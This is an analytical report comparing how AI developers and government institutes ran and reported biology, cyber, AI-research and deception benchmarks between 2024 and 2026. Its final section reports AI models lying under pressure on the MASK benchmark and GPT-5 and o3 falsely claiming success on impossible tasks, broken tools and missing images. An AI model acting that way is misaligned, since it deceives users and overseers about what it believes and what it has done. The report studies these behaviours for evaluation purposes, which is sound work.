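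On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%) in at least one of ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). By the institutes' formula, the standard error on o1's score is about 8 percentage points, so the lead is suggestive at best. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency joined US AISI's specialists in reading the transcripts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the models' strengths would carry over to real operations, which the scores don't measure.

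On the UK tasks, by contrast, o1 solved 79% at the lowest level, while the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level, both solved 46%. These results may reflect the set-up as much as the model. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they adjusted their prompts and agents to help it recover. They wrote that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

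Even US AISI's own Cybench results changed between the two reports. In November, the best average success rate per attempt was 26.5%. In December, US AISI used the same four models for comparison, with the same limits on attempts and messages, and the best of them reached 30%. A difference of a few points between two rounds of testing by the same institute could therefore come from small changes to the agent or from chance.

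Still, US AISI had now run three public benchmarks on models from rival companies with nearly the same method and published the details. This was closer to a shared test than anything in earlier system cards. In both reports, the institutes called their findings preliminary and said that readers should not take them as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

### Advice to the labs

After Cybench came out, observers outside the labs were also recommending that developers use good open-source tests, naming InterCode-CTF, Cybench and the tasks that Google DeepMind had released. They suggested METR's autonomy tasks more tentatively, and warned that running them was no substitute for giving METR access to the model.

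There were two arguments for this. A developer with no test of its own for some danger could borrow one. A developer that had its own test would still learn something from a public one, even if the public one was no better, and outsiders would find it easier to understand the result and to predict how later models would do.

The advice also addressed the two main objections to publishing tests, dangerous information and contamination. Developers could share sensitive tests privately with other labs, governments and outside evaluators, and publish a small sample. FutureHouse had done something similar with LAB-Bench, but it published most of the questions and withheld the rest.

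Another recommendation let developers use easier tests or put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities, as long as they left a large safety margin and ran the full test before a model became dangerous. This is a sensible way to save work, but it made it less likely that results would be fully comparable, because two companies could run Cybench with very different amounts of effort.

### The order of events

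Developers sometimes reported results on outside benchmarks before the governments did. Google DeepMind reported results on InterCode-CTF in March 2024, seven months before the institutes tested Claude, and neither joint report used it. OpenAI included METR tasks in its GPT-4o system card before UK AISI published results on the tasks it had adapted from METR. RE-Bench appeared in developers' system cards in 2025 but was not used in either joint test.

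US AISI was an early user of LAB-Bench and Cybench. It ran both before 22 October 2024, about three months after LAB-Bench came out and two months after Cybench. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release, four weeks before they published the full report. They also gave OpenAI their initial findings on o1 before its release. Publication dates are therefore an imperfect guide to when each company learned what a government was testing.

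The table gives the latest possible date where the record doesn't settle the first appearance in a card. InterCode-CTF is there for comparison.

| Benchmark | Release | First use in a joint government test | Use by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | December 2023 | Neither test | Google DeepMind, research paper, March 2024 |
| LAB-Bench | 16 July 2024 | US AISI, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; published 19 November 2024 | Several developers' system cards, by 2025 at the latest |
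| Cybench | August 2024 | US AISI, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; published 19 November 2024 | Several developers' system cards, by 2025 at the latest |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | Neither test | Several developers' system cards, 2025 |

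## 2025: the same biology tests in several companies' reports

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published results on a new virology test from SecureBio, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, followed in August. The four companies also used parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP, in different combinations. Readers could now put the four companies' biology results side by side, but they had used different questions, answer formats and human baselines.

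### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind WMDP, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has compared the safety tests of eight AI companies. WMDP tests what a model knows, whereas the VCT tests whether it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The model reads about a laboratory problem, often with an image, and judges several statements about it.

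The questions cover growing and isolating viruses, altering their genes and fixing failed experiments. SecureBio chose virology methods that could serve both research and misuse, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. Much of the knowledge is tacit, learned at the bench and seldom written down. A high score therefore suggests that a model could advise a virologist as an experienced colleague would, but it doesn't show that the model could help someone plan an attack or get hold of a pathogen.

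Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score is low partly because the questions are hard and partly because the scoring is strict. In the multiple-response format that SecureBio recommends, the solver must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit. There are 32 ways to mark a question with five statements, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% when picking one answer from five.

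SecureBio does not publish the questions. Anthropic got them through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI described its set as "fully held-out". OpenAI had the questions before SecureBio published its recommended scoring. This early access may help explain why the test spread quickly.

The number of questions varies between sources. OpenAI used 350 in April 2025, SecureBio gave a total of 322 in 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279, of which 172 need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions in that last set, so leaving out the image questions barely changes the human baseline. It may change a model's score much more, because many models are worse at reading images than text.

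### What the four companies ran

The table covers biology and chemistry in the 2025 cards. ProtocolQA, SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences), FigQA (figures) and Cloning Scenarios are categories of LAB-Bench.

| Test | OpenAI, o3 (April) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | xAI, Grok 4 (August) and Grok 4.1 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Single answer, early question set | Multiple-response | Single answer, early question set | Text-only questions, answer format not stated |
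| LAB-Bench | ProtocolQA, rewritten as open-ended | ProtocolQA, SeqQA, FigQA, Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA, SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA, FigQA, Cloning Scenarios (Grok 4.1 only) |
| WMDP | No | No | Biology and chemistry | Biology and chemistry |
| BioLP-Bench | No | No | No | Yes |
| Private biology tests | Two sets written with Gryphon Scientific | Tests from Deloitte, SecureBio and others, plus a trial with people | Open-ended questions that experts assessed | None |

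These four companies were unusually open. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for Llama 4 without describing them, and it found no biology or chemistry tests for the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba models it checked.

#### Virology

Only Anthropic used the recommended format, and it set its threshold at the experts' 22.1%. Claude Opus 4 exceeded the threshold, but the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 already had, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reported that Claude had gone from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year.

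In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) used the single-answer format and a human baseline of 40%. Every model it tested beat this baseline, including the much older GPT-4o. Google also used the single-answer format, under the name VMQA, but published no human baseline for it.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a score of 60% for the version that developers use and 71% for the consumer version. xAI compared both with the experts' 22.1% and called the performance superhuman. It didn't say whether the model had to pick one answer or all the correct ones, and it didn't explain why two versions of the same model scored 11 points apart.

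In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the full set, including the image questions, and its 52.0% was the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded. Grok 4 had apparently scored higher eight months earlier, but xAI probably ran an easier test. It left out the image questions and may have used single answers, though it did not state the format.

#### Laboratory skills

Three companies ran ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as multiple-choice tests, so these two are the closest the reports come to a shared set. But Cloning Scenarios has at most 41 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, and modest differences between companies' models on it mean little.

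The choice of categories also affected how dangerous a model looked. Anthropic's threshold required a model to match the human baseline in all four of its categories. Without search or biology software, Claude Opus 4 matched or exceeded the baseline in three, but it missed the threshold because it fell far short on figures (FigQA). Google left FigQA out, and Opus 4 would have met the threshold if Anthropic had done the same.

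xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows the same weakness. Grok 4.1 scored 34% on FigQA, where people scored 77%, and 46% on Cloning Scenarios, where people scored 60%. On ProtocolQA it equalled the human score of 79%. xAI warned that these baselines probably understate what experts can do in a field they know well.

BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, also tests models on laboratory protocols. A model has to find and correct mistakes in common protocols, and another model grades its answers. Experts scored 38.4%. The developer version of Grok 4 scored 47%, and Grok 4.1 scored 37%, a drop that xAI did not explain. None of the other three companies reported BioLP-Bench in these cards. Comparing scores between companies would have required knowing which model graded the answers, since a more lenient grader would raise the score.

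#### Chemistry

The reports shared much less evidence on chemistry. Only Google and xAI reported a chemistry benchmark, and both used WMDP's chemistry questions. The two versions of Grok 4 scored 83% and 85%, compared with a human baseline of 43%. Both scores are well above GPT-4's in 2024.

OpenAI prioritized biology because it considered biological threats potentially more severe, and it used the biology results to judge the whole category. Anthropic gave a similar reason for running no chemistry tests of its own. It relied on work by the UK and US institutes and did not publish their results. Readers therefore could not compare either company with any other on chemistry.

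### How OpenAI changed ProtocolQA

In the original ProtocolQA, the model reads a laboratory protocol that contains an error, along with a description of what went wrong, and picks the right fix from a list. OpenAI removed the options from 108 of these questions, so the model had to write a short answer. This is closer to real work, since a person with a failed experiment isn't given a list of possible fixes.

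The original human scores no longer applied, so OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. All of the o3 and o4-mini models scored below the consensus, and only one beat the median. It was a version of o3 that could browse the web and that OpenAI had trained to answer unsafe requests.

The change in format therefore reversed the impression readers would get. Anthropic and xAI reported models that matched or beat people on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, while OpenAI reported models that mostly did worse than people on questions from the same source. The models, set-ups and people tested all differed, so readers cannot tell from the cards whether o3 was weaker than its rivals at this work.

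*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an earlier post on the o1-preview results, examined whether ProtocolQA and other tests were clearly easier than helping a novice, and whether the model clearly failed them. If both were true, the results would be good evidence that the model couldn't help a novice. The post concluded that OpenAI's report did not show this. Making ProtocolQA harder left more room for scores to rise but also made a low score less reassuring, because a model might fail the harder questions and still be useful to a novice.

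OpenAI also acknowledged that contamination was possible, because a model could have seen online discussions of the original questions in training even when it couldn't browse.

### Private tests beside the shared ones

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. Epoch AI counted any closed question set with automatic grading as a benchmark, whether shared or private. The rest were trials with people, expert red teaming and longer tasks, and these had more influence on some of the decisions.

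OpenAI wrote two question sets with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. One has long-form questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI used o1-preview to grade the answers and adjusted the grading with a biosecurity expert. OpenAI considered this set close to saturated. The other has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, some of which only people who had tried a protocol could answer. No model matched the experts' consensus score of 80%, but almost all beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%.

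When it tested GPT-5 later in 2025, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, an open-ended test on errors that scientists meet in real laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute also lists four external tests that SecureBio ran on GPT-5, covering virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and very rare expert knowledge.

Some of these private sets cover the same topics as the VCT, but their results are harder to interpret from outside. OpenAI's card compared models with the average expert on virology, the median expert and the expert consensus on ProtocolQA, and the 80th-percentile expert and the expert consensus on tacit knowledge. Because the expert baseline differs between tests, a model can beat "experts" on one and lose to them on another.

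Anthropic had outside experts grade the answers to Deloitte's 33 weapons questions by hand, and compared Opus 4 with novices, people with some training and specialists. It set the threshold at beating the specialists on 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, while two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18. Anthropic thought the human grading made these scores unreliable, so the drop of one question is almost meaningless.

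Private tests can leak too. Anthropic worked with Faculty.ai, an AI company, on computational biology tasks meant to measure whether a model could analyse something new. It found that models could reach very high scores on some of them by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training.

In the end, the tests that most influenced Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 were ones that no rival could run:

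- In a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% on Deloitte's marking scheme, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable and 5 times a significant additional risk.
- Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic treated the task as evidence of danger, and 0.72 on the other.
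- Deloitte's red teamers found substantially higher risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The trial result was under Anthropic's limit, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which it applied as a precaution. OpenAI put o3 below High for biology and later treated GPT-5 as High. Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro below its alert threshold, and xAI published no classification for Grok 4 but added filters for biological and chemical weapons. Claude Opus 4, o3 and Grok 4 had all beaten their developers' expert baselines on the VCT, so the shared test can't explain why the verdicts differed.

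### Grading the reports against STREAM

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and compared STREAM with reporting rules in other fields, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. They stated that STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still score well if the developer described it fully.

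The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

1. Threat relevance: which danger the test relates to, what score would suggest or rule out that danger, and an example question.
2. Test construction: the number and type of questions, how the test's makers wrote and checked the marking scheme, and who or what graded the answers.
3. Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and how the testers drew out its best performance.
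4. Model performance: average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. Baseline: how people did and how the developer recruited them, or an explanation of why there is no human baseline.
6. Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time available to consider the results, and any disagreements.

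Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a single test. For example, a developer has to answer either three questions about human graders or three about an automatic grader. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and have that body confirm this in the report.

Reed and colleagues, two of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, then applied STREAM to three reports that predate it: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and whose reports were detailed enough to compare. The sample was therefore small and favoured the more open companies.

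Two analysts usually graded each benchmark separately, and all three researchers then settled any disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst made the initial assessment for Gemini. They marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The team sent its results to each company's safety staff and considered their objections before finalising the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about whether those criteria were the right ones.

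Reed and colleagues found that at least one report satisfied or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one test, and eight of these were fully satisfied somewhere. Individual tests did much worse:

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 that applied |
| OpenAI, long-form questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
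| Google, VCT and WMDP (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

On the VCT, Google reported confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with human and expert baselines, but Reed and colleagues examined Google's benchmark results in more detail and found comparisons only with other Gemini models. Their account is therefore more convincing for these tests.

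When published expert scores, which Google's card did not include, were added to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven, though, because the experts took the harder multiple-response version of the test and Gemini took the single-answer version.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discussed three of them in detail:

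- **Example questions.** Developers may worry about giving attackers information or contaminating the test. Reed and colleagues suggested removing sensitive details, such as the name of a pathogen, and argued that publishing one question carries little risk of contamination.
- **Full details of elicitation.** These might help attackers or have commercial value. A developer could show them to an outside body and have it confirm that the testing followed good practice.
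- **What would have changed the conclusion.** OpenAI had internal thresholds that indicated when a model might be dangerous, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither company set out in public how the results would combine into a different verdict.

The missing elicitation details are the biggest obstacle to comparing results between companies. The reports also omit what would have led to a different verdict, which mainly makes each company's own decision harder to trust.

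Epoch AI had argued that benchmarks are the only tests whose results readers can easily compare over time and between companies. The STREAM comparison only partly supports this. A question set is much easier to repeat than a trial with a few dozen people, but its format has to stay the same, and OpenAI's virology result shows what can happen when it changes.

### How the answer format hid o3's improvement

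OpenAI's card shows the same VCT score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1. A reader would conclude that the models were already good at virology, since both scored above the 40% human baseline, and that o3 was no better than o1.

SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format. On 322 questions, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. If the two scores are independent, the 9-point gain is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

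Reed and colleagues suggested that the easier, single-answer format might have reached its saturation point. Suppose, in a made-up example, that statements A and C about a failed experiment are both true. One model is sure of A but doesn't know about C, while a better model knows both. The single-answer version lists A with several false statements, so both models pick A and get full marks. In the multiple-response version, the weaker model misses C and gets nothing, while the better model gets full marks.

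The two single-answer scores would be close if most of the questions that o1 got wrong were also too hard for o3 because they required image-reading skill or laboratory experience that neither model had. Chance may also have narrowed the gap, since a score of 59% on 350 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which could hide a real lead of a few points.

The strict format makes small differences look larger. Suppose every question had five statements and a model had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. A model that was right about 81% of statements would get all five right 35% of the time, and one that was right about 85% would do so 44% of the time. Under these assumptions, o3's 9-point gain would come from only a 4-point improvement in judging individual statements. The multiple-response format is better at detecting progress, but the gain in score doesn't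 show how much virology knowledge improved.

The format also affects how far ahead of people a model seems. In OpenAI's test, o3 scored about one and a half times the human baseline (59% against 40%). In SecureBio's test, it scored about twice the baseline (44% against 22.1%).

The questions also differed slightly between the two tests, because OpenAI's o3 report and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report both used an early version of the VCT rather than the final one. The comparison of o1 with o3 is fairly reliable, because each pair of scores came from one tester using one format. The drop in o3's score from 59% to 44% is less informative, because the questions and the tester changed along with the format.

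OpenAI's report on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a 2026 model, lists a test called "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting", which suggests that OpenAI had switched to SecureBio's recommended format. That would make its newer virology scores easier to compare with Anthropic's, but no longer comparable with the 59% it had published for o3.

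## 2025: partial overlap in cyber, autonomy and deception tests

Four companies reported results on versions of the same biology tests, but their tests overlapped much less in hacking, AI research and deception. The Future of Life Institute listed the tests that eight companies had published in these areas by November 2025, and only two public benchmarks appeared under more than one company. Anthropic and xAI both used Cybench, Stanford's set of hacking competition tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

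The table covers the four companies that reported the most.

| | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | OpenAI, GPT-5 (August) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | xAI, Grok 4 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tasks | Cybench (37 of 40 tasks), CyberGym | Over 100 capture-the-flag tasks | InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box | Cybench (all 40 tasks), WMDP's cybersecurity questions |
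| Other hacking tests | 23 private tasks, simulated networks | Simulated networks, private tasks from Pattern Labs | In-house tasks, key-skills benchmark | Third-party testing, no details given |
| AI research | SWE-bench Verified (45 tasks), two in-house suites, staff survey | SWE-bench Verified (477 tasks), MLE-bench, PaperBench, SWE-Lancer, two tests based on internal work, testing by METR | RE-Bench (five of seven tasks) | None |
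| Deception | Behavioural audits, testing by UK AISI and Apollo Research | Four tests of false or unfounded answers, testing by Apollo Research | Stealth and situational awareness tests | MASK |
| Persuasion | Checks for manipulation within the audits | None | None | MakeMeSay |

Google's column is based on the institute's reading of Google's model card and its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The institute's entries for the other three companies closely match their system cards, with a few errors. It credited xAI with only qualitative hacking results, although xAI published scores. It also omitted METR and Apollo Research from its OpenAI entries, which made OpenAI seem to rely more on its own tests than it did.

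### Hacking

xAI reported that Grok 4 solved 43% of Cybench's 40 tasks without the help of subtasks. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Claude solved more than 80% of 37 tasks when it had 30 attempts at each. A reader might conclude that Claude was about twice as good at hacking.

Anthropic left out three tasks because its infrastructure couldn't run them, but this can't explain much of the gap. Grok 4's score of 43% is about 17 of 40 tasks, so without those three it would have solved between 14 of 37 (38%) and 17 of 37 (46%).

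The number of attempts matters far more, since allowing 30 tries instead of one can multiply a model's score. Anthropic also plotted Claude's scores for smaller numbers of attempts, which would have allowed a closer comparison if xAI had stated how many attempts Grok 4 had. The companies treated refusals more similarly. xAI removed its safeguards for these tests, and Anthropic checked for refusals and found that they had not lowered Claude's performance.

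According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also selected more than 100 publicly available hacking tasks, known as capture-the-flag tasks, which an in-house expert sorted into high school, collegiate and professional levels. OpenAI did not name the tasks, so a rival could not run the same set. It ran each task 16 times and reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed.

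Both OpenAI and Anthropic used cyber ranges as well. These are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The ranges had little in common beyond the name:

- Anthropic's came from a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University and had 25 to 50 machines each. Claude had to break in, move through the network and steal important data. On five of the ranges no Claude model got any of this data, and Anthropic took that as evidence that Claude couldn't run a serious attack mostly on its own.
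- OpenAI's had five scenarios of light or medium difficulty. In one, the model had to gain higher access rights in a small network. The main GPT-5 model solved none of the five without hints.

OpenAI's range results also show how much chance can matter when success is rare. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI model, failed the access-rights scenario in all 16 attempts for its own system card, but solved it once in 30 attempts for the GPT-5 card. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the two results are consistent.

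### Google's key-skills benchmark

Hacking benchmarks mostly test exploitation, which means finding a weakness in a system and using it. Real attackers also have to gather information about the target, prepare their tools, avoid detection and keep control of a machine once they are inside. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, set out to test these other stages too in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Their work became the basis of Google's key-skills benchmark.

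They argued that AI is most dangerous where it makes an expensive part of an attack cheap. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept such attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. The researchers therefore looked for the costly parts before choosing any tasks:

1. They analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
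2. They looked for the bottlenecks in each type, meaning the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. They used records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative costs.
3. They picked 50 unpublished tasks that tested the skills needed at these bottlenecks. The tasks came from Pattern Labs, an outside security company.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks. Its success rate was 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities, 11% on gathering information, 30% on developing malware and 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection. A benchmark with only exploitation tasks would therefore have tested only the weakest of these four skills.

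Part of this difference may come from the tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that the model did better on operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. A model might therefore score well on hiding an intrusion because the exercise was short, yet be poor at hiding a real one.

The benchmark also remained a set of staged exercises. As in other capture-the-flag tests, the model had to find a hidden flag, in this case with up to 30 commands, although some tasks took place in simulated networks or required it to evade security software. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure how much money or time AI would save an attacker at each stage of an attack, but the results they published were success rates, which don't measure those savings.

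For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute lists eight key-skills challenges instead of 50, so Google seems to have used a smaller set or counted the tasks differently. Google used these challenges to test whether the model could help human attackers. It used InterCode-CTF, its in-house tasks and Hack The Box to test whether the model could attack on its own. The model crossed an early-warning threshold for helping attackers but did not reach the capability level itself.

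Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all judged that their models fell short of serious hacking risk. Gemini reached a warning level that Google had set below its main threshold, but a different test or a higher warning level could have given a different result. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. These results therefore don't show that Gemini was the most dangerous of the four.

One outside company, Pattern Labs, produced much of this evidence. It tested GPT-5 on evasion, simulated network attacks, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, the same three types of task that Google used. GPT-5 solved 25 of 36 challenges, but none of the four hard ones. The company later renamed itself Irregular and helped Anthropic write its 23 private challenges.

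Three rivals used hacking tasks from the same supplier, but readers could not compare their results. The companies did not publish the tasks, so outsiders could not tell whether any were the same. The turn limits also differed, with 30 per task for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 for GPT-5.

### AI research

Among the models in the institute's comparison, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had results on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Google ran five of the seven tasks and left out the other two because they needed internet access, which it considered a security concern. It used METR's own agent software with minimal changes and compared the model with human experts. Anyone comparing Google's average with METR's would have to recalculate METR's for the same five tasks. Google concluded that the model had not reached its thresholds for automating or speeding up AI research.

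OpenAI had written most of its own tests for this risk, which it calls AI self-improvement. At least three of them are available to other developers:

- MLE-bench has 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a given problem. The agent gets the data, a graphics processor and usually 24 hours, and OpenAI counts how often it does well enough for at least a bronze medal. For GPT-5, OpenAI used 30 of the competitions, choosing ones that needed less data and time. ChatGPT agent had the highest score, 9%.
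- PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce recent AI research papers from scratch, including the code and experiments. The full set has 20 papers, and detailed marking schemes divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. OpenAI used the ten papers that needed the least external data.
- SWE-Lancer asks an agent to do commercially valuable programming work, such as adding features and fixing bugs. Professional engineers wrote the tests that check each solution.

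None of the other companies in the comparison reported any of the three. To get a comparable score on MLE-bench or PaperBench, a company would also need to use the same subset as OpenAI, which left out the larger tasks. OpenAI made its use of subsets clearer in the card for a later model, GPT-5.2-Codex, by calling the two tests "MLE-bench-30" and "Paperbench-10".

Rivals could not run some of the other tests. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and whether it could diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major company project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored 2% on the second test. Anthropic ran two in-house suites and asked seven of its researchers whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fully replace a junior colleague, and all seven said no.

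These private tests are closer to the danger that developers worry about, a model speeding up the company's own research. But each one measures progress at a single company, on that company's code, so a score of 2% at OpenAI can't be used to compare Claude with GPT-5.

#### SWE-bench Verified as an autonomy test

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The model receives a bug report from a Python project on GitHub, along with the project's code, and writes a fix. Automatic tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI had people review an earlier version of the benchmark and remove tasks with unclear descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. Anthropic chose this set, a university benchmark that its competitor had revised.

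Developers used a coding test as a safety test because AI research involves a lot of programming. A model that can't fix bugs without help probably can't run research projects without help, so a low score is reassuring. The tasks also come from real work, and a computer can grade them. Human estimates of how long each task takes roughly indicate how much work the model can do without supervision.

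Anthropic's framework set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and Anthropic wanted stronger security in place by the time a model reached it. The test used the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should take an engineer more than an hour. A model would pass if it solved more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. Since some of these tasks may take less than two hours, a model could pass slightly too early, which is safer than passing too late.

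Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20.4 of the 45 tasks, or 45.3%. Anthropic had used only 42 tasks for earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.1 had solved 43.8% of those. Without Sonnet 4.5's results on the three new tasks, readers can only place its score on the original 42 between 41% and 49%, so its apparent lead over Opus 4.1 might come entirely from the change in the test.

The score also had little effect on Anthropic's decision. Although Sonnet 4.5 was below the 50% mark, Anthropic wrote that its models were "arguably at this point", and it had put the stronger security in place. To rule out the next threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, it relied mostly on its second in-house suite and the staff survey. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 on the second suite, below the limit of 0.6. Some tasks in the other suite were already saturated. On one, Claude sped up the training of a small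 language model 5.5 times, compared with four times for an expert's solution.

OpenAI used the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it had confirmed would run on its systems, and averaged the results of four attempts at each. These tasks include many quick fixes that Anthropic left out, so the two companies' percentages on the benchmark aren't comparable.

OpenAI even used two set-ups for the same model, GPT-5. The 74.9% score it announced at launch came from the default setting for how much the model writes, while its safety tests used the maximum setting. Announcing the score at launch was also a commercial use of the benchmark.

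The institute found no AI research tests for xAI, and Grok 4's card reports none. OpenAI also had METR test GPT-5 for three weeks. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and that this would probably stay true after some further progress. It based this partly on information from OpenAI about the model's training.

### Deception

xAI measured deception with MASK, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues. MASK separates lying from being wrong. A model that gives a false answer because it doesn't know better is mistaken, and MASK counts an answer as a lie only if the model contradicts what it appears to believe.

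The test compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. In a made-up example, a tester tells the model that it works for a company whose product has failed a safety check, and a customer asks whether the product passed. In a separate conversation without that pressure, the tester asks the model directly what happened. The model lied if it told the customer that the product had passed but consistently acknowledges the failure when there is no pressure.

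Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions. xAI counted a question against the model only if the model's beliefs were consistent, so a model that gives different answers each time it is asked in private would have a lower lying rate without being more honest. xAI also found that telling the model to be honest in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) reduced lying, so a rival would need to know which instructions Grok had received to make a fair comparison.

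MASK had an unusual role at xAI, whose safety framework made a dishonesty rate below 50% on the benchmark its misalignment criterion for releasing a model. xAI planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks later. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The criticism is largely right, because MASK tests whether a model will say something false under pressure, and a model that would sabotage its developer's work could still pass.

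But because xAI used a public test with a published limit, outsiders could see when a model exceeded it. The week after xAI published its framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to the same essay, xAI didn't directly acknowledge exceeding its limit. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

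xAI kept using MASK, but its later scores are harder to compare. It used the 1,000-question set again for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, after training the model to be more honest. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it was using a modified version. It also corrected the MASK results in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publication.

The other companies tested for different kinds of deception. OpenAI defined it as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it has done. It gave GPT-5 programming tasks that were impossible to complete, web tools that didn't work, and questions about images that it had removed. It then measured how often the model pretended to have succeeded:

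| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Broken web tools | 11% | 61% |
| Missing images | 9% | 87% |

GPT-5's rates are much lower than Grok 4's 43%, but MASK gives a model a reason to lie, while OpenAI's tests give it an opportunity to hide a failure, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 in similar situations, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. The improvement over o3 is therefore good evidence that the training worked in those situations, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 is honest elsewhere. OpenAI's fourth test, AbstentionBench, came from outside the company and measures whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer.

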